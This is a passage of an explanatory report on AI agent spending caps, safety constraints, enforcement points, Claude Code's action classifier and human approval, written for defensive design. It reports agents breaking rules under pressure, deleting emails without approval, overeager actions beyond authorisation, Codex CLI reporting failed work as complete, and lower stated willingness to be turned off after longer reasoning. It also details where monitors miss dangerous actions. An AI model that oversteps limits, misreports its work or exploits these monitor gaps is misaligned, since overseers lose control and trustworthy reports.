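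Even software outside the model can get the total wrong when several agents share a budget. Suppose three sub-agents check a shared allowance of $10 at the same moment. Each reads a balance of $10 and spends $8, for a total of $24. Khan tested this kind of race, and the sub-agents overspent in all 30 trials. They overspent in none when a lock let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and deduct from it. For a single agent, a four-line counter had worked as well as Khan's much longer tool.

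Some costs are also hidden from the deployer. Khan notes that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens, and a cap on the visible answer may not limit them. A deployer that uses models that produce these tokens needs the provider to enforce a limit too.

### How much a limit can save

For one copy of the agent and one budget period, the most that a fault or fraud can cost is:

L = min(C, r × v × T)

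The most the retailer can lose is the smaller of C and r × v × T, where C is the cap, r is the rate of actions, v is the highest value of one action, and T is the time until someone notices and stops the agent. The refund agent can issue 30 refunds a minute of up to $100 each, or $3,000 a minute. If staff take 20 minutes to stop it, the retailer could lose $60,000 without a cap and $10,000 with a $10,000 cap.

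Under this formula, a faster reaction reduces the maximum loss only if staff stop the agent before it reaches its cap, which takes three minutes and twenty seconds. Cutting the reaction time from 20 minutes to 5 would therefore make no difference, but cutting it to 2 minutes would reduce the maximum loss to $6,000. An alert that fires when a copy reaches half its allowance would help staff react that quickly.

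The cap has to cover everything that can fail together. If the retailer runs 40 copies of the agent and each has its own cap, one trick that works on all of them can cost 40 × $10,000, or $400,000, in the same few minutes. A cap shared by all copies prevents this, but the retailer has to choose its size. On a day with 980 honest claims averaging $40, customers are owed about $39,000. A shared cap of $60,000 would leave room for a busy day and reduce the worst case by 85%. But a fraudster who used it up at nine in the morning would leave honest customers without automatic refunds until midnight.

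The formula assumes that spending stops at the cap, so any spending beyond it, as in Bartak's tests, adds to the loss. A daily cap also resets, so a fraud that empties one copy's allowance every day for a week before anyone notices costs $70,000. A weekly or monthly cap is therefore worth having as well. Setting only a monthly cap is just as easy a mistake. *Burned $1400 in an Hour*, on the discussion site BestHub, describes a case in which the coding tool Cursor had a monthly limit but no daily or per-task one, and a loop spent $1,400 within an hour. The company refunded the user.

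### Runaway spending

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, includes this problem in its list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users make excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. One form is "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill by exploiting pay-per-use pricing. The recommended defences include per-user quotas, timeouts, limits on queued and total actions, and designs that keep part of a service working under heavy load.

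The risk rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP now stresses the gap between the attacker's costs and the victim's, because one carefully written message can trigger a long and expensive chain of reasoning and tool use. Counting requests is therefore no longer enough, and OWASP calls for spending caps and controls that count tokens. The ranking is weak evidence of how common the problem is, since a practitioner vote made up three quarters of the weighting and recorded incidents only one quarter.

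Many expensive failures involve no attacker. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company was using an agent to correct its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, a formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. At that average rate of over $800 a minute, a hard cap of $1,000 would have stopped the spending within about 72 seconds. The cap might not have prevented the disruption, and the $50,000 does not include any losses from it.

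In another case, Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that his agent had spent $1,000 on tokens over a weekend, as Fortune (2026) reported. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, adds that Jenkins had set the agent's wallet to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty, so the wallet had no upper limit. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) that he had seen mistakes "in the millions", though he was launching a product to prevent them.

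Khan's catalogue is the most systematic evidence. It contains 63 confirmed overruns between 2023 and 2026 in 21 software frameworks for building agents, each with a quotation from a public bug report or a similar statement. Two people classified the reports independently. They mostly agreed on which were real incidents, but only moderately on what had caused them. The catalogue shows that overruns recur in unrelated projects, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen, because Khan went looking for them. It also leaves out closed commercial platforms. Most of the other accounts come from companies that sell cost controls, and these accounts rarely give enough detail for an outsider to check.

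### Whether agents plan within a budget

An agent that could predict its own token use would reach its limits less often, and could ask for help before it did. So far, agents are poor at this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software-repair tasks, four times each. The largest run of a task typically used twice as many tokens as the smallest, and sometimes 30 times as many. The models' advance estimates of their token use were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Runs that used more tokens were not much more successful, and they often involved reopening and re-editing the same files. A cap that stops the largest runs may therefore prevent less useful work than it seems to.

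Lin and colleagues asked for estimates during the task instead. They recorded complete runs without a budget, replayed each one to the same model step by step, and asked how much more it would need or whether success had become impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, information search, software repair and warehouse management. All five models' estimates were too optimistic. In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model rated success impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

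Developers can improve on this by showing an agent its used and remaining budget for each tool at every step, as in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025). *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that training on stated budgets made agents more likely to stay within them, including budgets they had not seen in training, but no method achieved perfect compliance in every setting. Repeatedly asking an agent to forecast its own use can waste tokens. In the replayed runs of *TokenCast* (2026), an agent that did this used more than half of all tokens on the predictions.

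Models have improved since most of these tests, which used systems such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The tasks were also mainly coding and puzzles, so the figures may not apply to an agent that handles refund claims.

### How a larger budget changes behaviour

An agent with more time and tokens can do more of its job, but it can also do more harm. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested 180 scenarios in which an attacker tried to lead an agent into unsafe behaviour. Raising the maximum number of exchanges from four to ten increased the share of unsafe outcomes from 43.3% to 49.4%. For failures that build up over many steps, the share rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The attacker also had more turns, so the increase may be due as much to the attacker's persistence as to anything the agent did with the extra time. That is a reason for the retailer to limit the length of conversations, since dishonest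 customers can keep arguing.

Extra reasoning before each answer has had more varied effects. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to recognise a harmful goal from pieces scattered through a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 7% at low reasoning effort to 60% and then 76% at higher settings. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while the share of safe answers from OpenAI's o3 rose slightly. These were answers to questions, so they do not show how either model would act. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, larger reasoning budgets were associated with more out-of-bounds conduct.

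Limits on reasoning and limits on action also affect each other. *Claw-Eval* (2026) found that raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased tool calls by 40% for GPT-5.4 and roughly doubled them for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%, while Gemini's rose from 32.3% to 55.9%. A deployer that allows more reasoning should therefore check whether its action limits still fit.

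A very small reasoning budget is not a safe default. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two small models capped at 4,098 tokens produced valid output only 4% and 14% of the time. With a cap eight times as large, these rates rose to 56% and 91%, but the models still made unsafe choices in 70% and 93% of cases. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that models' errors were less consistent in runs where they reasoned or acted for longer. The link was much stronger for runs that happened to be long than for runs that were given a larger budget. A claim that takes the refund agent unusually long is therefore worth a clerk's attention, even if the agent is well within its limits.

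### Harm that stays within the limits

A badly placed limit can stop an agent after it has acted but before it has checked its work. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's work into phases and found that, on average, preparation, exploration and repair took up the first 74% of its steps, followed by testing. A cap at three quarters of the average run would leave the code changed and almost all of the testing undone. The refund agent could fail in the same way if it paid first and looked up the courier's record afterwards. The retailer should make the agent check the record before paying, reserve enough of the budget to finish the check, and pass the claim to a clerk if the budget runs out.

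Limits also fail when they count the wrong thing. Lowering the retailer's caps would hurt honest customers long before it stopped the fraudster who spreads $95 claims over many accounts. Counting refunds by delivery address or bank card would catch some of this fraud, since those are harder to get many of than accounts. The same problem occurs within a single task. Microsoft points out that the gateways many companies use to control costs check one request at a time, while a task consists of many.

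When several companies handle a transaction, each may be unable to count purchases that go beyond the user's instructions. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and is charged anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction not to buy.

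Resource limits are least useful against a single irreversible action that uses few resources. Leaking a customer's address, for example, takes a few tokens and no money. The 2026 data deletion at the software company PocketOS also used very little of any resource that a budget would limit. A cap on such actions helps only if it is set at zero, which makes it a rule about which actions the agent may take.

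## Safety constraints and the points where they are enforced

A *safety constraint* is a condition that must always hold, such as "never send one customer's address to another". Unlike a budget, which shrinks as the agent uses it, a constraint applies equally to the first action and the thousandth. Engineers and machine-learning researchers define the term differently, which affects how much protection a constraint gives.

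### Two definitions

Nancy Leveson, who has shaped how engineers define safety constraints, describes them in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* as the relationships among a system's variables or components that make up its safe states. In one of her examples, the power must never be on while the access door to a high-voltage source is open. Either condition is safe by itself, so the constraint has to cover both. A constraint for the refund agent might be that no payment goes out unless the order exists, belongs to the person asking and has not been refunded before.

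Leveson attributes accidents to missing or unenforced constraints, often in systems where every part works as specified. The software on the Mars Polar Lander shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface because it mistook sensor noise for a sign of landing. The fraudster with ten accounts exploits the same kind of weakness, since the retailer has no constraint that covers refunds across accounts.

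In machine learning, a safety constraint is usually part of an optimisation problem. Developers define a reward R for useful behaviour, a cost C for harmful behaviour and a threshold d. Training then searches for the behaviour that does the following:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E is the expected value, the average over all the situations the system meets. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard way to formalise safety in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions.

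### Why a bound on the average is not a prohibition

Suppose the retailer's threshold allows one leaked address per 1,000 conversations. With 980 claims a day, the agent could leak an address almost every day and still satisfy the constraint, although each leak would be a violation under Leveson's definition.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), an influential method for training language models, starts from the requirement that every response to every prompt be safe. Because that is so hard to guarantee, the method limits the expected, or average, cost instead. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe how this can fail. In their example, a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and +5, where any cost above zero means the response is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a threshold of zero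 even though half its responses are unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

They also trained a real model that started below the threshold even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. More training under the average bound did not make it safer, because it already satisfied the bound. Their alternative counts every negative cost as zero, so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The average in the example then becomes +2.5, which exceeds the threshold. Training on this measure led to fewer unsafe responses, but Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model with none may be impossible.

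If costs cannot be negative and the threshold is zero, the average bound is mathematically the same as a prohibition, since a single violation would raise the average above zero. Training only approximates that result, and only for situations like those in the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee even the average bound, and proposes a method that guarantees it with a stated probability.

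An average is still the right measure for harms the retailer can tolerate at a low rate, such as small mistaken refunds. But the retailer needs to prohibit address leaks, and training alone can't enforce that prohibition.

### Six places to enforce a constraint

In Leveson's summary of control theory, a controller needs a goal, the power to act, a model of the system and feedback about the system's current state. A safeguard that lacks one of these cannot enforce its constraint. For example, a filter without access to the courier's records cannot enforce a rule about lost parcels.

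| Enforcement point | Information available | Information missing | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Examples and ratings collected before release | The retailer's policy and the claim in hand | The provider |
| Written instructions | Whatever text the agent is working from | Facts nobody has put in that text | The retailer's staff |
| Input and output classifiers | The messages or actions passed to them | Facts outside those messages | Whoever runs the classifier |
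| Fixed rules in code | Specific fields, such as amount and order number | Meaning and intent | The retailer's engineers |
| Tool permissions | Which account wants which operation | Whether the operation makes sense in this case | Whoever manages the accounts |
| Isolation | Which files and network addresses a program tries to reach | Whether the use of an allowed connection is legitimate | Whoever runs the servers |

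Training applies wherever the model runs, and Qi and colleagues say that it makes violations less frequent while safeguards at run time catch the rest. The size of the reduction depends on the model and the situation. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1, a small and now old model, never gave rule-breaking advice in text. With access to tools, it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested newer models under pressure to meet a performance target. When the target was only an incentive, Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 56.4% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 45.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 never misbehaved, but the sample was small, so its true failure rate could be as high as 8.8%.

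Written instructions are easy for the retailer to change, but the agent may not follow them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them where a hard mechanism is available. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule, such as by making a payment that needed two signatures and had one. The agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it, and in 32.2% when the same rule was in an internal document. Telling the agents to keep going until the task was done, and prompting them again when they stopped, raised these rates to 8.5% and 43.6%.

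Agents that broke a rule had usually read it first. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations by agents told to keep going, the rule had appeared before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. Under the same pressure, models broke document rules at rates ranging from 1.0% to 89.7%. Every scenario forced a conflict, so these rates do not show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The results do suggest that the retailer should put its most important rules in the agent's instructions, not only in a policy document that the agent looks up.

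An instruction can also be lost in compaction, a common step in which the software replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted none before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some without approval in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

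In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), five models behaved safely as long as the summary kept the constraints, and became much less safe when it left them out, so shortening the text does not seem to be the problem in itself. Wang and colleagues built a tool that stores constraints separately and adds them back after each summary. It preserved more than 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for the compaction methods they tested.

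Input classifiers screen what reaches the agent, such as a customer's message or a web page, and output classifiers screen its planned replies and actions. Both kinds can classify text by meaning, so they can recognise "my parcel never came" in any wording. However, they can make mistakes, and they can check only what someone has chosen to pass to them.

Fixed rules in code do not interpret language. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a refund tool whose policy lets only a user named John issue refunds, of $500 or less. The published code allows only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The error is harmless, but it illustrates a warning in *ToolGuardian* (2026) that even a rule that always gives the same answer may not be correct or complete. AWS's system checks each tool call outside the agent and blocks anything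 that no policy allows, but it covers only calls that pass through its gateway. If the refund agent could reach the payment service another way, the rule would not apply.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a fixed gate of this kind with coding agents. With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden actions in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. Without it, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs. The study was meant to show whether a written rules file also changes what agents do at such boundaries, but a setup error made that comparison impossible.

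Enforcing fixed rules need not slow an agent down much. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied such rules to simulated airline and retail customer service, including refund details, and average running time changed by less than 7%. Writing the rules takes more effort, but *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that automatically turns a written policy into checks. These checks rely only on what users and tools have reported, never on the agent's own claims.

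Permissions determine which operations an account may perform, and they work best when enforced by the system that carries out the operation. Rules that match the text of a command are weaker. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a user can require approval for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, but the rule does not match the same command with an extra option before "push". By contrast, if a database account lacks the right to delete records, the database rejects the deletion however the agent phrases the command.

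Isolation means running the agent in a *sandbox*, an environment from which it can reach only chosen files and services. It limits the damage even when every other safeguard fails, but how well it does so depends on what people leave in the sandbox. Dhuri's test environment accidentally contained access keys for four AI companies, and one agent printed all of them, although no agent used another company's key. Isolation also cannot separate good uses of an allowed connection from bad ones. The refund agent needs access to the payment service, and fraudulent refunds would go through the same connection as legitimate ones.

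### The classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it used to ask the developer before most of these actions. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company describes a classifier that takes over this review, because people who must approve everything stop paying attention. The design combines several of the enforcement points above:

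1. Actions on a fixed allow-list, such as reading or searching files, run immediately because they cannot change anything. Users can add narrow rules of their own. Auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, which would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, since the developer can review them later in the project's version history.
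3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including system commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents. The filter is a language model that answers only yes or no, with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If the filter flags an action, the model receives the same material again and reasons about it before answering. Claude Code blocks the action only if this slower check also objects.
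5. After a block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive Claude's explanations, because Claude might argue that an action was safe or that the user had implicitly approved it. It also does not receive the results of tool calls, where an attacker's instructions are most likely to appear. A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for Claude when something looks like a prompt injection.

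The classifier does not see Claude's messages or the tool results, so it sometimes lacks relevant context. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude found the name in a list or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, however, adding Claude's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

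According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier now also receives the project's file of standing instructions for Claude. This helps it apply the project's rules, but a mistaken or planted line in the file could mislead both the agent and the classifier. Settings that loosen the classifier's rules are better protected, because Claude Code ignores them if they are in the project folder, where they could arrive with someone else's code.

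After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which limits how often an agent can retry. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% over three attempts and 98% over 20. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower. If no user was present, the original design ended the run when it reached the limit. Claude Code now refuses the action and the agent keeps working, which weakens the limit in unattended runs.

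### Why the slower check misses more

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real *overeager* actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
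| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check only reviews actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can release them but cannot catch what the filter missed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate, as happens whenever two checks must agree before an action is blocked. The figures imply that it releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives and about 11% of the dangerous ones. The two stages therefore form a single layer of defence that is more precise than the filter alone.

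In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that an action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

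### Ten dangerous calls in 10,000

Error rates can mislead when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls that need review, of which 10 are dangerous. A classifier that blocked nothing would be right 99.9% of the time. With Anthropic's rates, the expected results are:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls blocked, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous calls missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
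| Harmless calls blocked, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocked calls that are dangerous | 1.1% | 17% |

With the fast filter alone, only about one in 90 blocked calls would be dangerous, and reviewers would soon expect every block to be a mistake. With both stages, about one in six would be dangerous. The slower check prevents about 809 false alarms but lets one more dangerous call through.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what each error costs. If a false alarm takes $2 of a clerk's time, 809 of them cost about $1,600, so the slower check is worth using only if the extra miss costs less than that. It also depends on how many calls are dangerous. If 100 of the 10,000 were dangerous, the slower check would let through about ten more of them, and would be worth using only if each extra miss cost less than about $154.

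The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Nine of them were misses, or 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In the example, that means an average of one to three missed calls. The fast filter's 6.6% is equally uncertain. It equals 3.4 of the 52 actions, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

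The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample contains none that everybody overlooked. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), adds a comparison with human reviewers and tests by outside companies.

### What false alarms cost

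A low false-alarm rate can still disrupt long tasks. If a session sends 500 harmless calls for review, a rate of 0.4% produces two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 87% if they occur independently. If each one ended the session, few long tasks would finish. Claude Code avoids this by letting Claude try another approach after a block, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. With the fast filter alone, the same session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 calls.

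When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the refund agent has fewer alternatives than a coding agent. A coding agent can often find another command that does the job, but an honest customer has no other claim to make. The retailer can send blocked claims to a clerk, so that a wrongful refusal becomes a delay, and should also check which customers are delayed. If the classifier is more likely to flag claims written in broken English, the false-alarm rate could be high for a particular group even when the overall rate is modest.

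### Constraints that conflict

An agent can sometimes satisfy either of two constraints alone but not both together. The retailer might tell its agent never to pay an unverified claim and never to refuse a valid one. If the courier's tracking system is down, the agent cannot know which rule applies to a missing parcel. The retailer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, or add a third option, such as holding the claim until the system is back.

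Agents resolve conflicts between rules differently when nobody has set an order of priority. Dhuri's rules file gave coding agents two rules that were each sensible on their own. They had to do exactly what each task asked, and they had to add unique reference numbers that stop a request from running twice. These rules conflicted when a task did not ask for the numbers. Three agents followed the task, while the fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed the reference-number rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the work was complete although it failed more than half of those tests.

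Anthropic instructs its classifier to apply "hard" prohibitions first, and nothing the user says can lift them. "Soft" prohibitions apply next, but a listed exception or a specific request from the user overrides them. A company can set a soft prohibition for all its developers, but any of them can cancel it by adding an exception to their own settings. A company that wants a rule to hold therefore has to make it a hard prohibition or block the action before it reaches the classifier.

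### Constraints that are too vague to check

A limit of $100 is easy to check, but "respect customers' privacy" requires judgement. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compared several kinds of constraint across eight models and found that privacy constraints had the highest violation rate for five of them. GLM-5 broke explicit rules in 2.7% of cases and privacy constraints in 41.7%. But precise rules do not guarantee compliance, as another model broke the explicit rules in 54.6% of cases.

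The retailer can make a vague constraint more enforceable by separating the parts that software can check. To protect privacy, it could restrict the order tool to the claimant's own orders and have software compare every address in an outgoing message with the one on the claimant's account. A classifier could then look for subtler disclosures, such as a hint that someone else in the household had ordered a gift.

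Fairness is harder to break down this way, because a single refusal rarely shows whether the agent treats similar customers alike. The retailer can compare refusal rates across groups each month, but this finds unfairness only after it has affected people. For an individual claim that depends on judgement, the remaining option is to require a person's approval before the agent acts.

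## Autonomy restrictions and whether they are kept

An AI system's *autonomy* is the set of decisions it may make without a person. The refund agent may issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, but a clerk must approve any larger refund. This restriction protects the retailer only if the clerk actually examines the claims and the agent cannot pay larger refunds without the clerk. Research from 2026 suggests that a deployer cannot assume that either condition holds.

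### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. A later scale for driving automation has shaped both regulation and industry practice. ARC adopts the five levels for agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are based on the role left to the user.

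| Level | User's role | Division of work | Example in the refund deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action | A clerk tells the agent to look up an order |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together, and the user can take over at any point | A clerk and the agent share the work on a disputed claim |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise or preferences | The agent asks a clerk whether a photo shows real damage |
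| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or a step is risky | The agent waits for a clerk before paying more than $100 |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency stop | The agent pays up to $100 on its own |

Other scales describe the AI system's role, and their labels can conflict with those in the table. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which a "consultant" is a level 2 AI system that helps only when a person calls on it. In the table, the consultant is a person at level 3, and the agent is in charge of the work. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, has four levels that depend largely on whether the system needs human confirmation to act, a requirement that software can enforce.

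The refund agent works at level 5 for small refunds and level 4 for large ones, so no single level fits it. A level also doesn't measure how much harm an agent can do. An agent that sorts complaints unsupervised may be less dangerous than one that prepares payments for approval. The retailer will therefore learn more by grading each kind of decision than by grading the agent as a whole.

### Autonomy, capability and access

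Autonomy differs from *capability*, which is what a system can do competently, and from *access*, which is what its tools and credentials let it reach. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, its tools, the environment it runs in, and a *harness* (the instructions and guardrails around the model). Capability comes mainly from the model, and access from the tools and the environment. Deployers often set autonomy in the harness, for example by requiring confirmation before the agent submits an expense claim.

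An agent's capability, access and autonomy can each change without the others. If the provider releases a better model, the refund agent becomes more capable, but its limit is still $100. If an engineer gives it a credential for the whole customer database, its access grows even though nobody has authorised it to browse other people's records.

Agents can also work with less autonomy than their capability would allow. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that Anthropic collected from Claude Code up to early 2026. Half of the agent's stretches of unaided work lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. By an outside estimate, one of the models in use had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is loose, because an agent may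 need far less time than a person for the same task.

### Four conditions for human approval

Human approval stops a dangerous action only if all of the following happen:

1. The action reaches a person before it takes effect.
2. The person notices the danger.
3. The person refuses.
4. The system abides by the refusal.

The chance that approval stops a dangerous action is the product of the chances that each of the four steps succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. If every step succeeds 80% of the time, approval stops only 41% of dangerous actions. A weak step also limits what the others can achieve. If half of dangerous actions never produce a prompt, even a perfect reviewer will miss that half.

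Involving people can still help, partly because they may know things the agent cannot find out, such as that a courier's depot flooded last week. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three experimental systems in which agents with human involvement outperformed fully autonomous ones. Those findings concern how well people and agents complete tasks together, however, not how well people spot one dangerous request among dozens of harmless ones.

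### Whether the action reaches a person

Many users switch the prompts off. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some system commands run without asking. Many of these rules were as broad as permission to run any Python script. About 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If dangerous actions are as common in those sessions as in others, users are never asked to approve a quarter of them.

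People also seem to oversee agents less on complex tasks. The Decoder reports that, among agents companies build on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

An approval step may come too late even if nobody has switched it off. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested 11 model configurations as business agents that could read records, make payments, approve requests and send messages. In most of their violations, the agents opened sensitive information before checking whether they were entitled to it. The refund agent could likewise read a stranger's purchase history while preparing a $400 refund. The clerk could then refuse the payment, but the agent would already have read the record.

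### Whether the person notices and refuses

Anthropic tested these two steps together in a controlled study that compared human reviewers with auto mode, Claude Code's classifier. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

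The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The published totals are detailed enough to work out how far the two kinds of reviewer overlapped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
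| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If auto mode and the human testers had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their failures had been independent of auto mode's. As a second layer behind auto mode, the testers were therefore even weaker than their overall catch rate suggests.

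These numbers warrant caution. The testers were not working on real projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own code is at risk, and they may have known less about what a normal command looked like. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The results cover only misses, so they do not show how many harmless commands either reviewer would have blocked. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which may be why auto mode did better than it had on Anthropic's real cases of overeager behaviour, where it missed 17%.

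The gap would remain even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, since they would still catch only 41%. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret, because Anthropic does not explain how it chose when each tester saw the dangerous command.

The study also measured only refusal, not why testers clicked. Some may have overlooked the danger, and others may have noticed it but clicked anyway because nothing real was at stake. A retailer would need to know whether its clerks miss the danger or click despite seeing it. Clearer prompts help a clerk who misses it, but not one who sees it and fears a reprimand for slowing down the queue.

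Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

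### Approval fatigue

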